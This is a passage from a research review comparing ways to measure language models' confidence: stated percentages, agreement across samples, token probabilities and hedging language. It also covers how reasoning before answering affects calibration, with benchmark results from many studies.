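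*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses this dependence to improve the calibration of activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's internal states in words. The method picks the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on a few questions with known answers. Five questions were enough. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0, depending on the model, and 1.0 was a safe choice when no answers were known.

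When the vendor fixes the temperature, an evaluator can still correct the confidence estimates afterwards. For example, if answers with 90% agreement across samples are right 70% of the time on test questions, 70% is the better figure to report for similar questions.

### Why a model can be consistently wrong

Even a perfect estimate of the answer distribution shows only how often the model will give each answer, not whether the answer is correct. If the training data repeat a misconception, the model may give the same wrong answer in 95% of samples, and taking 1,000 samples would only measure that rate more precisely. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, but not errors that a model has learned and repeats.

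Consistency is still informative if many errors are arbitrary. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) drew 20 replies per question at a temperature of 1. They compared the share that agreed with the model's greedy reply (its reply at a temperature of 0) with the share that was correct. For a seven-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, the two shares were highly correlated, so agreement helped predict which questions the model would get right, but it generally overstated how often the model was correct.

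### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning r before its answer a, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all possible chains:

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(a | r, x)

P(r | x) is the probability of the reasoning chain, and P(a | r, x) is the probability of the answer given that chain. *PiCSAR* (2025) uses the same two factors to choose between chains. The logprob of a final answer gives only P(a | r, x) for the one chain the model sampled.

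Suppose an evaluator runs a question ten times. Seven chains of thought end in A and three in B, and the final token has a probability of 0.99 in every run. The logprob from any single run therefore gives 99% confidence, whether the answer is A or B. If the remaining 1% in the three B runs belongs to A, averaging over the ten runs gives A a probability of (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01)/10, or about 70%. Counting the answers also gives 70%. The logprob from a single run misses the uncertainty about which chain the model will write, because the chain has already settled the answer by the final token.

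So a vendor that restored logprobs for only the final answer would not restore the missing signal. In this example, adding those logprobs to the ten text replies only reduces the standard error of the estimate from 0.145 to 0.142. They would help more on questions where the chains end with answer probabilities nearer 60%.

An experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows how earlier text can inflate the probability of the final answer. A vision-language model reasoned through and answered each of 200 visual mathematics problems several times in a row, with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in context. Its answer probabilities showed some uncertainty in the first round but were close to 1 after the second, although accuracy had not improved. The paper argues that a single chain of reasoning that builds towards a conclusion has the same effect to a lesser degree.

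Logprobs for the whole chain would not solve the problem either. A chain of 1,000 tokens with an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, and the sum runs over an enormous number of such chains. Averaging the token probabilities within one chain gives a more manageable number, but that number does not necessarily measure correctness. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that in a small reasoning model such a score mostly reflected the chain's length.

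GPT-6 Sol and Luna return logprobs only with reasoning switched off, so the evaluator gets the probability of an answer without any reasoning chain. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from the probability summed over chains. The two may be close when reasoning rarely changes the answer. Sarfati and colleagues found that forecasts were largely fixed before the reasoning began, and that one pass without reasoning recovered the eventual answer and confidence. There is less reason to expect the two probabilities to agree on a long calculation, where the model needs the chain to reach the answer.

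Repeated sampling estimates the sum directly and needs only the output text. Each sample has to include a new chain, because ten answers sampled after the same chain would be nearly identical and the estimate would again be 99%.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence needs neither logprobs nor repeated runs, but the model generates the number as text, so it can vary between replies. For example, the model might give "95" a probability of 0.60, "90" 0.25 and "70" 0.15. The average is 90%, but a single reply shows only one of the three values. An evaluator can estimate the average by asking several times.

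Stated confidence, unlike consistency, can be low for an answer that the model always gives. Depending on its training, a model could answer "Almaty" in all 20 samples and state 40% confidence each time.

Models first learn to predict human text, using a standard training penalty called log loss that pushes the probability of each token towards how often that token comes next in the training data. Suppose people who write "I'm 90% sure" are right 60% of the time. A model that predicted their text perfectly would write "90% sure" as often as they do, and the penalty would not push it to write 60% instead. The writers were also describing their own knowledge, which is different from the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that stated confidence depends on both whether the model has internal information about its uncertainty and whether it expresses that information accurately.

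Later training rewards whole replies, often with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Such a reward ignores the stated confidence, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model states high or low confidence. Many benchmarks also give 0 for "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 more on average than admitting ignorance. Training on human preferences can also distort token probabilities, and it may raise stated confidence further if raters like confident replies.

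A *proper scoring rule* would give the model a reason to state the right number. It is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Let η be the chance that an answer is right and c the stated confidence. The expected Brier penalty is

η(1 − c)² + (1 − η)c² = (c − η)² + η(1 − η)

Since η(1 − η) does not depend on c, the penalty is lowest when c = η. Many reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. For example, the absolute difference between confidence and outcome has an expected value of η(1 − c) + (1 − η)c, which is lowest at c = 1 whenever η is above 0.5. The table shows the three incentives for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

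| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected absolute penalty | Expected right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Only the Brier penalty favors 70%. The absolute penalty favors 100%, and the right-or-wrong reward is indifferent.

A model produces probabilities for tokens, so the rule has to apply to those. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, a training method for stated confidence, average the Brier penalty over qᵢ, the probability of writing each whole number i from 0 to 100:

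Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They prove that the expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to η. If the chance of being right is 0.667, that number is 67. The method needs no examples of correct confidence levels, only questions with known answers.

The proof describes the best possible result of training, which a real model may not reach. A model that does well on the training questions may also state the wrong confidence on other kinds of questions. Other rewards can also change which stated confidence scores best. Suppose raters effectively add a bonus of 0.2c for sounding sure. The Brier penalty minus the bonus is then lowest at c = η + 0.1, so even a perfectly trained model would overstate its confidence by ten percentage points, or by less when η is above 0.9, because c can't exceed 100%.

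## Benchmark comparisons of the signals on the same questions

How well each signal works depends on what a model learned in training, so researchers compare signals by asking a model questions with known answers and scoring each signal on the same questions. In 2023, one influential paper found stated confidence surprisingly well calibrated, and another found it badly overconfident.

### Stated confidence against repeated sampling

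*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat, all tuned on human preferences. The models answered, in their own words, 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science-exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the official one. One prompt asked for a guess and the probability that it was correct. Others asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counted as the answer.

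Tian and colleagues mainly compared stated confidence with sampling consistency, although people often remember the paper as a win for stated confidence over token probabilities. They estimated what the paper calls the model's conditional probability by drawing ten replies to each question and taking the share that gave the most common answer. They did not use logprobs, which many closed models did not offer. For the Claude models, they also kept the default top_p of 0.7, which tends to raise agreement among replies.

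With GPT-4, ECE on TriviaQA was 0.078 for agreement between samples and 0.024 for a single guess with a stated probability. The same change lowered ECE only slightly on SciQ, from 0.219 to 0.201, and from 0.445 to 0.350 on TruthfulQA. Asking for four guesses lowered these two much further, to 0.056 and 0.198. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, the paper's best-known claim, that stated confidence often halves the calibration error, therefore depends on prompts that ask for several guesses. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not improve its stated confidence.

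TruthfulQA is the most interesting of the three sets because agreement cannot reveal a misconception that a model repeats every time. Tian and colleagues measured how well each signal ranked the answers using the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which plots accuracy as an evaluator keeps more answers, starting with the most confident. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, the area was 0.462 with agreement and 0.622 with a single stated probability. On TriviaQA, agreement was slightly ahead, at 0.950 against 0.937. Claude 1 was an exception to the general pattern. On SciQ, its stated confidence had a higher ECE than agreement (0.265 against 0.216) and a smaller area (0.663 against 0.786).

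Xiong and colleagues got much worse results from stated confidence. Their plain prompt was "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." Over eight datasets, including arithmetic, law and business ethics, average ECE ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4 to 0.52 for GPT-3. Average AUROC was 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for GPT-3, the latter barely better than chance.

They then drew five replies per question from GPT-3.5 on five of the datasets. Agreement among the replies had an average AUROC of 0.730 and an average ECE of 0.187, compared with 0.564 and 0.250 for a single confidence stated after step-by-step reasoning. The largest gain was on grade-school arithmetic, where AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927, probably because calculation errors vary from one reply to the next.

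Xiong and colleagues also tried the several-guesses prompt from Tian and colleagues. With it, a single reply had an average ECE of 0.178, slightly better than agreement across five replies, but a lower AUROC of 0.652. The two papers therefore conflict less than their abstracts suggest. In both, stated confidence from the several-guesses prompt is on average calibrated about as well as agreement, or better. Xiong and colleagues add that agreement is better at picking out the errors.

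Combining the two signals improved calibration but barely changed AUROC. On GPT-4, again with five replies per question, agreement alone had an average ECE of 0.120 and an average AUROC of 0.669 over six datasets. A method that also used the model's ranking of its guesses had an ECE of 0.069 and an AUROC of 0.676.

The wording of the request accounts for part of the remaining gap. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) tested 17 prompts, ten of their own and the rest from both papers, on 11 models and ten datasets. They scored only stated confidence. In their single-guess prompt, Tian and colleagues ask for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer is correct, while Xiong and colleagues ask for a confidence from 0 to 100 in their plain prompt. The probability wording gave better-calibrated numbers, particularly with larger models.

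The best prompt for large models asked for a "best guess" and the probability that it was correct, explained what the number should take into account, and included five examples. The stated probabilities then differed from accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points. Models with seven or eight billion parameters did best with the plain probability wording, and adding examples or asking for multiple guesses made their numbers worse. A prompt copied from a paper on large models may therefore work poorly on a small one. Even with these prompts, confidence stayed high as accuracy fell across datasets. Larger models were better calibrated mostly because they got more answers right.

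There is less evidence on newer closed models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared three signals on GPT-4.1 mini, using 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Agreement had an ECE of 0.30, the average of ten stated confidences 0.32, and P(True), the model's verdict on its own answer, 0.39. Their rank correlations with correctness were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19, respectively, but the margins of error were so wide that this order could be due to chance. The stated-confidence result also covers only 39 questions, because the software could not extract a confidence from the other replies. A score that averaged the signals' rankings had an ECE of 0.13, which again suggests that combining signals improves calibration.

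Ding has far more data on agreement alone. In a graduate course, 53 participants drew 50 replies to each of their assigned questions at a temperature of 1. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's replies agreed 89% of the time on average, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time. Even when at least 80% of the replies agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had lower agreement (82%) and slightly higher accuracy (52%).

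Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern in a smaller check on 48 questions, with 94% agreement and 58% accuracy, although the Claude models may have reasoned internally before answering. Asking a second vendor's model only partly solves the problem. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of the shared questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those.

### Stated confidence against token probability

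*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested real logprobs on a larger scale. The researchers gave 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and six open-weight models from Meta, Microsoft and Google. They left out Claude and Gemini because their APIs did not return logprobs at the time. The prompt asked for the letter of the correct answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in a fixed template, and the models ran at a temperature of 0. The researchers compared the stated confidence with the probability of the letter, so both signals referred to the same answer in the same reply.

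Token probability ranked the answers better than stated confidence did for all nine models. AUROC was 0.87 for token probability and 0.70 for stated confidence with GPT-4o, 0.84 and 0.58 with Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.70 and 0.52 with GPT-3.5. The stated numbers did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones because their typical value was between 90 and 100 for every model.

The difference would matter to a hospital that wanted a doctor to check the doubtful answers. At the token-probability threshold that best separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones, 98% of the answers above the threshold were right, compared with 66% of those below it. For stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%, so a larger share of the answers the doctor checked would already be correct. Bentegeac and colleagues chose each threshold on the same questions they used to score it, so the separation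 would probably be a little weaker on new questions.

Token probability had a much smaller advantage in calibration. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.09 with token probability and 0.10 with stated confidence, and both had a calibration error below 10 percentage points. Some of the larger models had lower calibration error with stated confidence. Token probabilities were too high, and GPT-4o's best threshold rounded to 100%, so an answer with a token probability of 99% counted as doubtful. Token probability ranks answers well, but it needs to be checked against accuracy before it is read as the chance that an answer is correct.

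In November 2026, Terranova and colleagues made the widest comparison of the signals on multiple-choice questions. They tested token probability, agreement among ten replies, stated percentages and hedging phrases on 23 open-weight models with one to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 general-knowledge questions in each of seven languages. They scored a phrase such as "possibly C" by matching it to similar phrases for which native speakers had given a range of confidence.

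Token probability was best in calibration and discrimination. Agreement came second in calibration, followed by hedging phrases, and stated percentages were worst. Some models gave less than 25% confidence in the option they had chosen out of four, which makes no sense as a probability because a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. English answers were the best calibrated, and differences between languages remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

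Asking a model for its confidence can make the token probability it is being compared with less well calibrated. The ECE of the letter's probability averaged 0.11 when the prompt asked only for a letter, but was 0.28 when the prompt also included examples of hedged answers and asked for a hedge. Terranova and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate prompts, but the model may then answer the two prompts differently, so the two signals are not scored on exactly the same answers.

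Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, ranked the signals differently. They tested 80 models, some of them reasoning models, on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. They used a single prompt to ask each model for brief working, an answer, a numerical confidence and hedging language, and a separate Llama 4 model scored how uncertain the wording sounded. The scores from hedging language generally had lower ECE and higher AUROC than either token probabilities or stated numbers.

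The token signal in that study was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole reply, including the working, so the one token that decided the answer had little weight. Bentegeac and colleagues tested perplexity, which also covers the whole reply, and it did worse than the letter's probability for every model (an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B). Tao and colleagues also found a flaw that inflates the AUROC of hedging language in small models. These models often didn't follow the requested format, and the judge scored such replies as very uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, so bad formatting predicted errors and made the AUROC high. The study is evidence that hedging is a usable signal, but not that it beats the probability of the answer letter.

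*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compares logprobs with stated confidence for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on a different kind of task, judging machine-written summaries that experts had already rated from 1 to 5. In the token method, called G-Eval, the model gives a rating, and the evaluator uses the logprobs to average over the possible ratings. In the stated method, the model judges whether the summary meets a criterion such as relevance and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.

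From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the stated scores matched the experts' rankings of the summaries more closely with each generation, while G-Eval's results fluctuated. With the two GPT-5 models, the stated scores also held up better than G-Eval's on the more subjective criteria. But the study measured agreement with expert ratings on just three criteria, and only one, faithfulness to the source, concerns factual errors. Hsiao's full prompt also had the model argue for both verdicts before stating its confidence, whereas G-Eval produced only a rating. The study does not overturn the medical result, but it is a reason to retest that result on newer models.

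Hsiao's prompt also included a warning that the model had been overconfident in past evaluations. On a separate test of whether claims matched a source text, that warning alone reduced calibration error by 3.6 percentage points in newer models and 4.5 in older ones. With the full prompt, the error fell from 9.1% to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4. The older models lost 1.8 points in balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on true and false claims), while the newer ones gained 0.7.

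The calibration of stated confidence has also improved between model generations. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scores only stated confidence, ECE fell from 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy rose from 67% to 76% for Opus and from 69% to 83% for Gemini, which alone would lower the ECE of an overconfident model.

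### Why the results differ

The table lists a representative result from each comparison of two or more signals. "Agreement" is sampling consistency, and "stated" is a numerical confidence.

| Study | Models and task | Calibration error (lower is better) | Ranking of answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-4, science questions, free text | Agreement 0.219; stated 0.201 (one guess) or 0.056 (four guesses) | Area under accuracy–coverage curve: agreement 0.820; stated 0.843 or 0.815 |
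| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-3.5, five tasks | Agreement 0.187; stated 0.250 (step by step) or 0.178 (several guesses) | AUROC: agreement 0.730; stated 0.564 or 0.652 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-4o, medical multiple choice | Both below 0.10 | AUROC: token probability 0.87; stated 0.70 |
| Tao and colleagues | 80 models, multiple choice with brief working | Hedging language generally best | Hedging language generally best |
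| Ding | GPT-4.1 mini, 50 science questions, multiple choice | Agreement 0.30; stated 0.32; P(True) 0.39 | Rank correlation: agreement 0.31; stated 0.21; P(True) 0.19 |
| Hsiao | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, judging summaries | Not compared | Stated holds up better than logprobs on subjective criteria |
| Terranova and colleagues | 23 open-weight models, multiple choice | Token probability best, then agreement, hedging phrases, stated | Token probability best |
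| Terranova and colleagues | Five open-weight models, free text | Token probability 0.537; hedging phrases 0.490 | AUROC: token probability 0.554; hedging phrases 0.564 |

*Calibration and discrimination.* Stated confidence compares best with the other signals on calibration. It is clearly worse than token probability at ranking answers, and usually worse than agreement. Ranking matters more to an evaluator who has test questions with known answers, because calibration is easier to fix. Tian and colleagues fitted a single parameter that stretches or shrinks all the confidences, and GPT-4's ECE for one stated guess on SciQ fell from 0.201 to 0.084. This kind of adjustment cannot raise AUROC, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged, and it carries over only to questions similar to those used for the fit. An evaluator without test questions with known answers cannot make the adjustment,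 so a well-worded request for stated confidence is more attractive.

*Multiple choice and free text.* Token probability did best on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer was a single letter. Terranova and colleagues repeated part of their test without showing the options, using five models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In this version, average token probability had an ECE of 0.537 and hedging phrases had an ECE of 0.490. Neither signal was much use, with AUROCs of about 0.56 and accuracy of 25–28%.

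Answer letters also distort the measured agreement between samples. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of them. Part of the agreement on a letter therefore came from position bias, and would not carry over to an open question.

The calibration of a signal from the same model can vary widely with the questions. GPT-4's single stated guess had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.350 on TruthfulQA. Token probability is just as sensitive. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, reports token-probability ECEs that were typically below 5 percentage points on school science questions, but GPT-4o's reached 55 points on questions about diagrams. Comparing ECEs from two studies with different questions therefore gives little evidence about which signal is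 better. The better signal may also change with the questions. Kim and Kang cite a 2024 comparison by Ni and others in which token confidence was better for less common questions. Kim and Kang's own experiments show that the method of measurement can change which signal looks better even for the same answers.

*Model size.* Stated confidence was nearly useless in the smallest models and improved with scale. In the medical study, its AUROC rose from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o, while that of token probability rose from 0.71 to 0.87. Terranova and colleagues and Tao and colleagues also found better calibration in larger models. Agreement between repeated samples may be an exception, since GPT-4.1 repeated itself more than GPT-4.1 mini but was no more accurate. Much of the evidence on token probability comes from small open-weight models, whose results therefore probably understate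 how good stated confidence is in the largest models.

Tian and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B before and after preference tuning and found that tuning generally worsened the calibration of its token probabilities, as OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning (further training on following requests) generally made token probability and agreement better at ranking answers but worse calibrated, while it improved the calibration of stated percentages and hedging phrases. This helps explain why stated confidence looked so good in 2023 compared with the preference-tuned models' own token probabilities.

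Tao and colleagues disagree in part, finding that tuning improved calibration and ranking for all three of their signals in the Qwen3 family. This may be because they measured token probabilities over the whole reply, and an untuned model that rambles or ignores the format will have odd probabilities throughout. Commercial APIs usually offer only the tuned version of a model, so customers cannot measure the effect of tuning on the models they use.

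### Which comparisons an API still allows

Anyone can repeat the comparison by Tian and colleagues on a current frontier model, because it used only text output. Even their version of P(True) used repeated true-or-false answers instead of logprobs. Ten replies to each of their 2,817 questions would cost about $700 in output tokens on Claude Opus 5, assuming 1,000 tokens per reply. Yang and colleagues' 17 prompts and Xiong and colleagues' tests of stated confidence and agreement also need only text, though the sampling would have to run at the vendor's default settings.

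The results would not be a clean replication, however, because GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 always reason before they answer, whereas the models of 2023 answered directly or after a few lines of working. If the ranking of the signals changed, it would be unclear from the test whether the reasoning or the newer model was the cause.

Repeating the medical study requires logprobs, so nobody outside the companies can do it on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are the clearest candidates because, with reasoning off, they return logprobs and accept a temperature setting, which is all that Bentegeac and colleagues used. Researchers could also repeat Hsiao's comparison and the token-probability part of Tao and colleagues' study on these two models.

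Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice test is harder to reproduce exactly. It rescales the probabilities of A, B, C and D, so it needs all four, but an API returns only the most likely tokens. According to Hsiao, OpenAI cut the maximum from 20 alternatives in GPT-4.1 to five in GPT-5.2. Five are usually enough to include all four letters, but variants such as a letter with a space before it can take some of the places. If a letter is missing, the evaluator can use the unscaled probability of the chosen letter, as the medical study did.

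## Benchmark tests of models that reason before answering

Results from models that answered directly may not apply to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which always reason first. In most tests, a model's stated confidence is better calibrated when it reasons before answering. But longer reasoning can make a model more confident in answers that are still wrong.

### Reasoning compared with no reasoning

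In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six open-weight reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two on general knowledge and four from hard multiple-choice tests. They prompted each model to work out an answer, think about how sure it was and choose one of ten confidence bands. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set.

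On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.129 for Qwen2.5 Instruct and 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model from the same family. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 72% and 73%, so higher accuracy does not explain the lower ECE. AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.782, but it rose more in the GLM-4 family, from 0.675 to 0.777. On the harder of the two knowledge sets, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was 7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version, but its ECE was 0.037 lower.

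The reasoning models used more of the confidence scale. Qwen2.5 Instruct put over 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the bands around 85% and 95%. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers more widely, although it rarely went below 55%. On the non-mathematical questions of SuperGPQA, one of the hard tests, reasoning reduced overconfidence. R1-Distill-Qwen had a Brier score of 0.305, compared with 0.416 for Qwen2.5 Instruct. Reasoning did little to improve how well confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones, and AUROC was close to chance for both models (0.537 and 0.522, respectively).

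The published results also probably contain a copying error, because QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode have identical figures throughout. The count of 33 may therefore include some results twice. The other four reasoning models show the same overall pattern.

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues then stopped the reasoning at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence. Calibration improved steadily as reasoning models produced more reasoning, but not as ordinary models did. Removing the passages in which a model tried alternatives or backtracked made calibration much worse. Telling the model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of this exploratory style.

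In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) argue that stated confidence mostly summarizes the alternatives a model has considered. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and controlled how long it reasoned. If the model stopped too early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. With the longest reasoning, AUROC reached 0.88. On factual questions, AUROC rose even though accuracy did not.

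Average confidence was still much too high. It stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. With 63% of answers correct, the overall average works out to about 89%, which is 26 points above accuracy.

Podolak and Verma also compared stated confidence with semantic entropy using about 220 tokens per question for each, enough for either one answer with 200 tokens of reasoning or ten short answers without reasoning. Semantic entropy over the ten answers had an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.72 for the confidence stated after reasoning. But the reasoned answers were right 55% of the time, compared with only 37% for the most common of the ten short answers. On factual questions the two AUROCs were closer, at 0.89 and 0.84.

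In a final test, a second model read only the reasoning and predicted the first model's answer and confidence. Its estimates were about as reliable as the first model's own. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no internal measure of certainty and must sample its own alternatives before stating its confidence. The test shows that the reasoning text contains enough information to estimate confidence, but it does not rule out an internal signal that shaped the text. Customers cannot repeat the test on most commercial models because vendors hide the reasoning.

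The point at which a model states its confidence also matters. As *CALIBER* (2026) explains, a confidence stated before reasoning estimates the chance that the model will solve the question,

P(right | question)

while one stated afterwards estimates the chance that a particular answer is right:

P(right | question, reasoning, answer)

When a commercial model's reasoning is hidden, its entire visible reply comes after that reasoning. Asking for confidence before the answer therefore does not produce an estimate made before the model works on the question, because the model may already have settled on an answer.

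### The effect of longer reasoning

Most of the evidence on reasoning length comes from commercial models tested through an API. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1 on five question sets, collecting each model's answers and stated confidence. The models often stated more than 85% confidence even when wrong. Claude was the best calibrated overall. Changing the prompt style, such as by asking for step-by-step analysis or several guesses, made little difference.

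One study tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong, the models became more confident but only slightly more accurate, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did.

The clearest result comes from questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, this average rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Extra reasoning can therefore make a model state higher confidence in a wrong answer, though selecting only these questions exaggerates the harm because it leaves out those where more reasoning corrected the answer.

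*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example in which gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, starts out unsure and becomes more confident as it reasons, although it finds no new information. With longer reasoning, wrong answers appeared earlier in the text and were repeated more often, frequently with invented supporting details.

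*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tests whether models can judge the strength of scientific evidence. Models were given statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with the confidence labels removed, and asked to guess whether the experts had written "low", "medium", "high" or "very high". As Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget grew, it guessed higher labels, and its accuracy stopped improving and then fell. The paper is often cited as evidence against long reasoning, but the models never stated how confident they were in their own guesses, so the results show little about whether models are right 90% of the time when they state 90% confidence.

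Access to a search engine raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on this task from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that information matters more than reasoning. However, the published reports print the labels next to the statements, so the model may have looked up the labels.

Longer reasoning has also reduced overconfidence in some tests. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) used tasks with many valid solutions, where a model can be overconfident that it has found them all. As the tasks became more complex, models with long chains of reasoning became less confident, while models with short chains stayed highly confident and missed more solutions. Changing the temperature had almost no effect on stated confidence.

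*ConfidenceBench* tested GPT-5 at three effort levels. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at high effort. Going from low to standard effort improved the score, but the difference between standard and high is too small to mean much with only 200 questions.

Reasoning therefore seems to improve calibration when it gives the model a chance to find an error or an alternative answer. When the model lacks a fact, a little reasoning may reveal its uncertainty, as in Podolak and Verma's experiment, but more may only produce arguments for a guess. Calibration measured at one level of reasoning effort may not hold at another.

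Mei and colleagues also had a fresh copy of the model review the first copy's reasoning and answer for flaws and give a new confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, when the prompt explicitly asked for flaws. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled. The method needs the reasoning text, which most current commercial models don't return in full, so an evaluator of those models could submit only the answer or a summary of the reasoning.

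### Token probabilities after reasoning

Token probability was the best signal in several tests of models that answered directly, but it has less of an advantage when a model reasons first. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities adjusted for calibration. In ordinary models, token probability was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in every case. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven cases, probably because the answer token's probability does not reflect uncertainty about which chain of reasoning the model writes. But stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would answer or abstain than of whether its answer was right.

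The most detailed study of token probabilities after reasoning is *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, presented at ICML in 2026. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the same study under a new title. The researchers tested five open-weight models with three to eight billion parameters on three sets of mathematical word problems. All five models wrote out their working, and two were reasoning models. The researchers compared "single-pass" estimates, which reuse the probabilities from the original reply, with "multi-pass" estimates, which require running the model again.

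The simplest single-pass estimate of confidence averages the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. Another averages the probabilities of all tokens in the reply, including the reasoning. P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct, is a multi-pass estimate.

Monte Carlo Dropout, also multi-pass, switches off a random part of the network on each run. The researchers kept the reasoning and answer fixed and measured how much the predicted answer tokens changed between runs:

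BALD = H(p̄) − (1/T) × Σₜ H(pₜ)

Here pₜ is the model's distribution over the next token in run t, p̄ is the average of the T distributions, and H is entropy. The result is zero if every run gives the same distribution and grows as the runs disagree more. A fixed formula converts this result into a confidence between 0 and 1.

The table shows the ECE of each estimate for three of the five models. GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, and GSMHard is a harder version.

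| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Answer tokens | Whole reply | P(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 82% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSMHard | 35% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | GSM8K | 65% | 0.304 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.168 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | GSMHard | 32% | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
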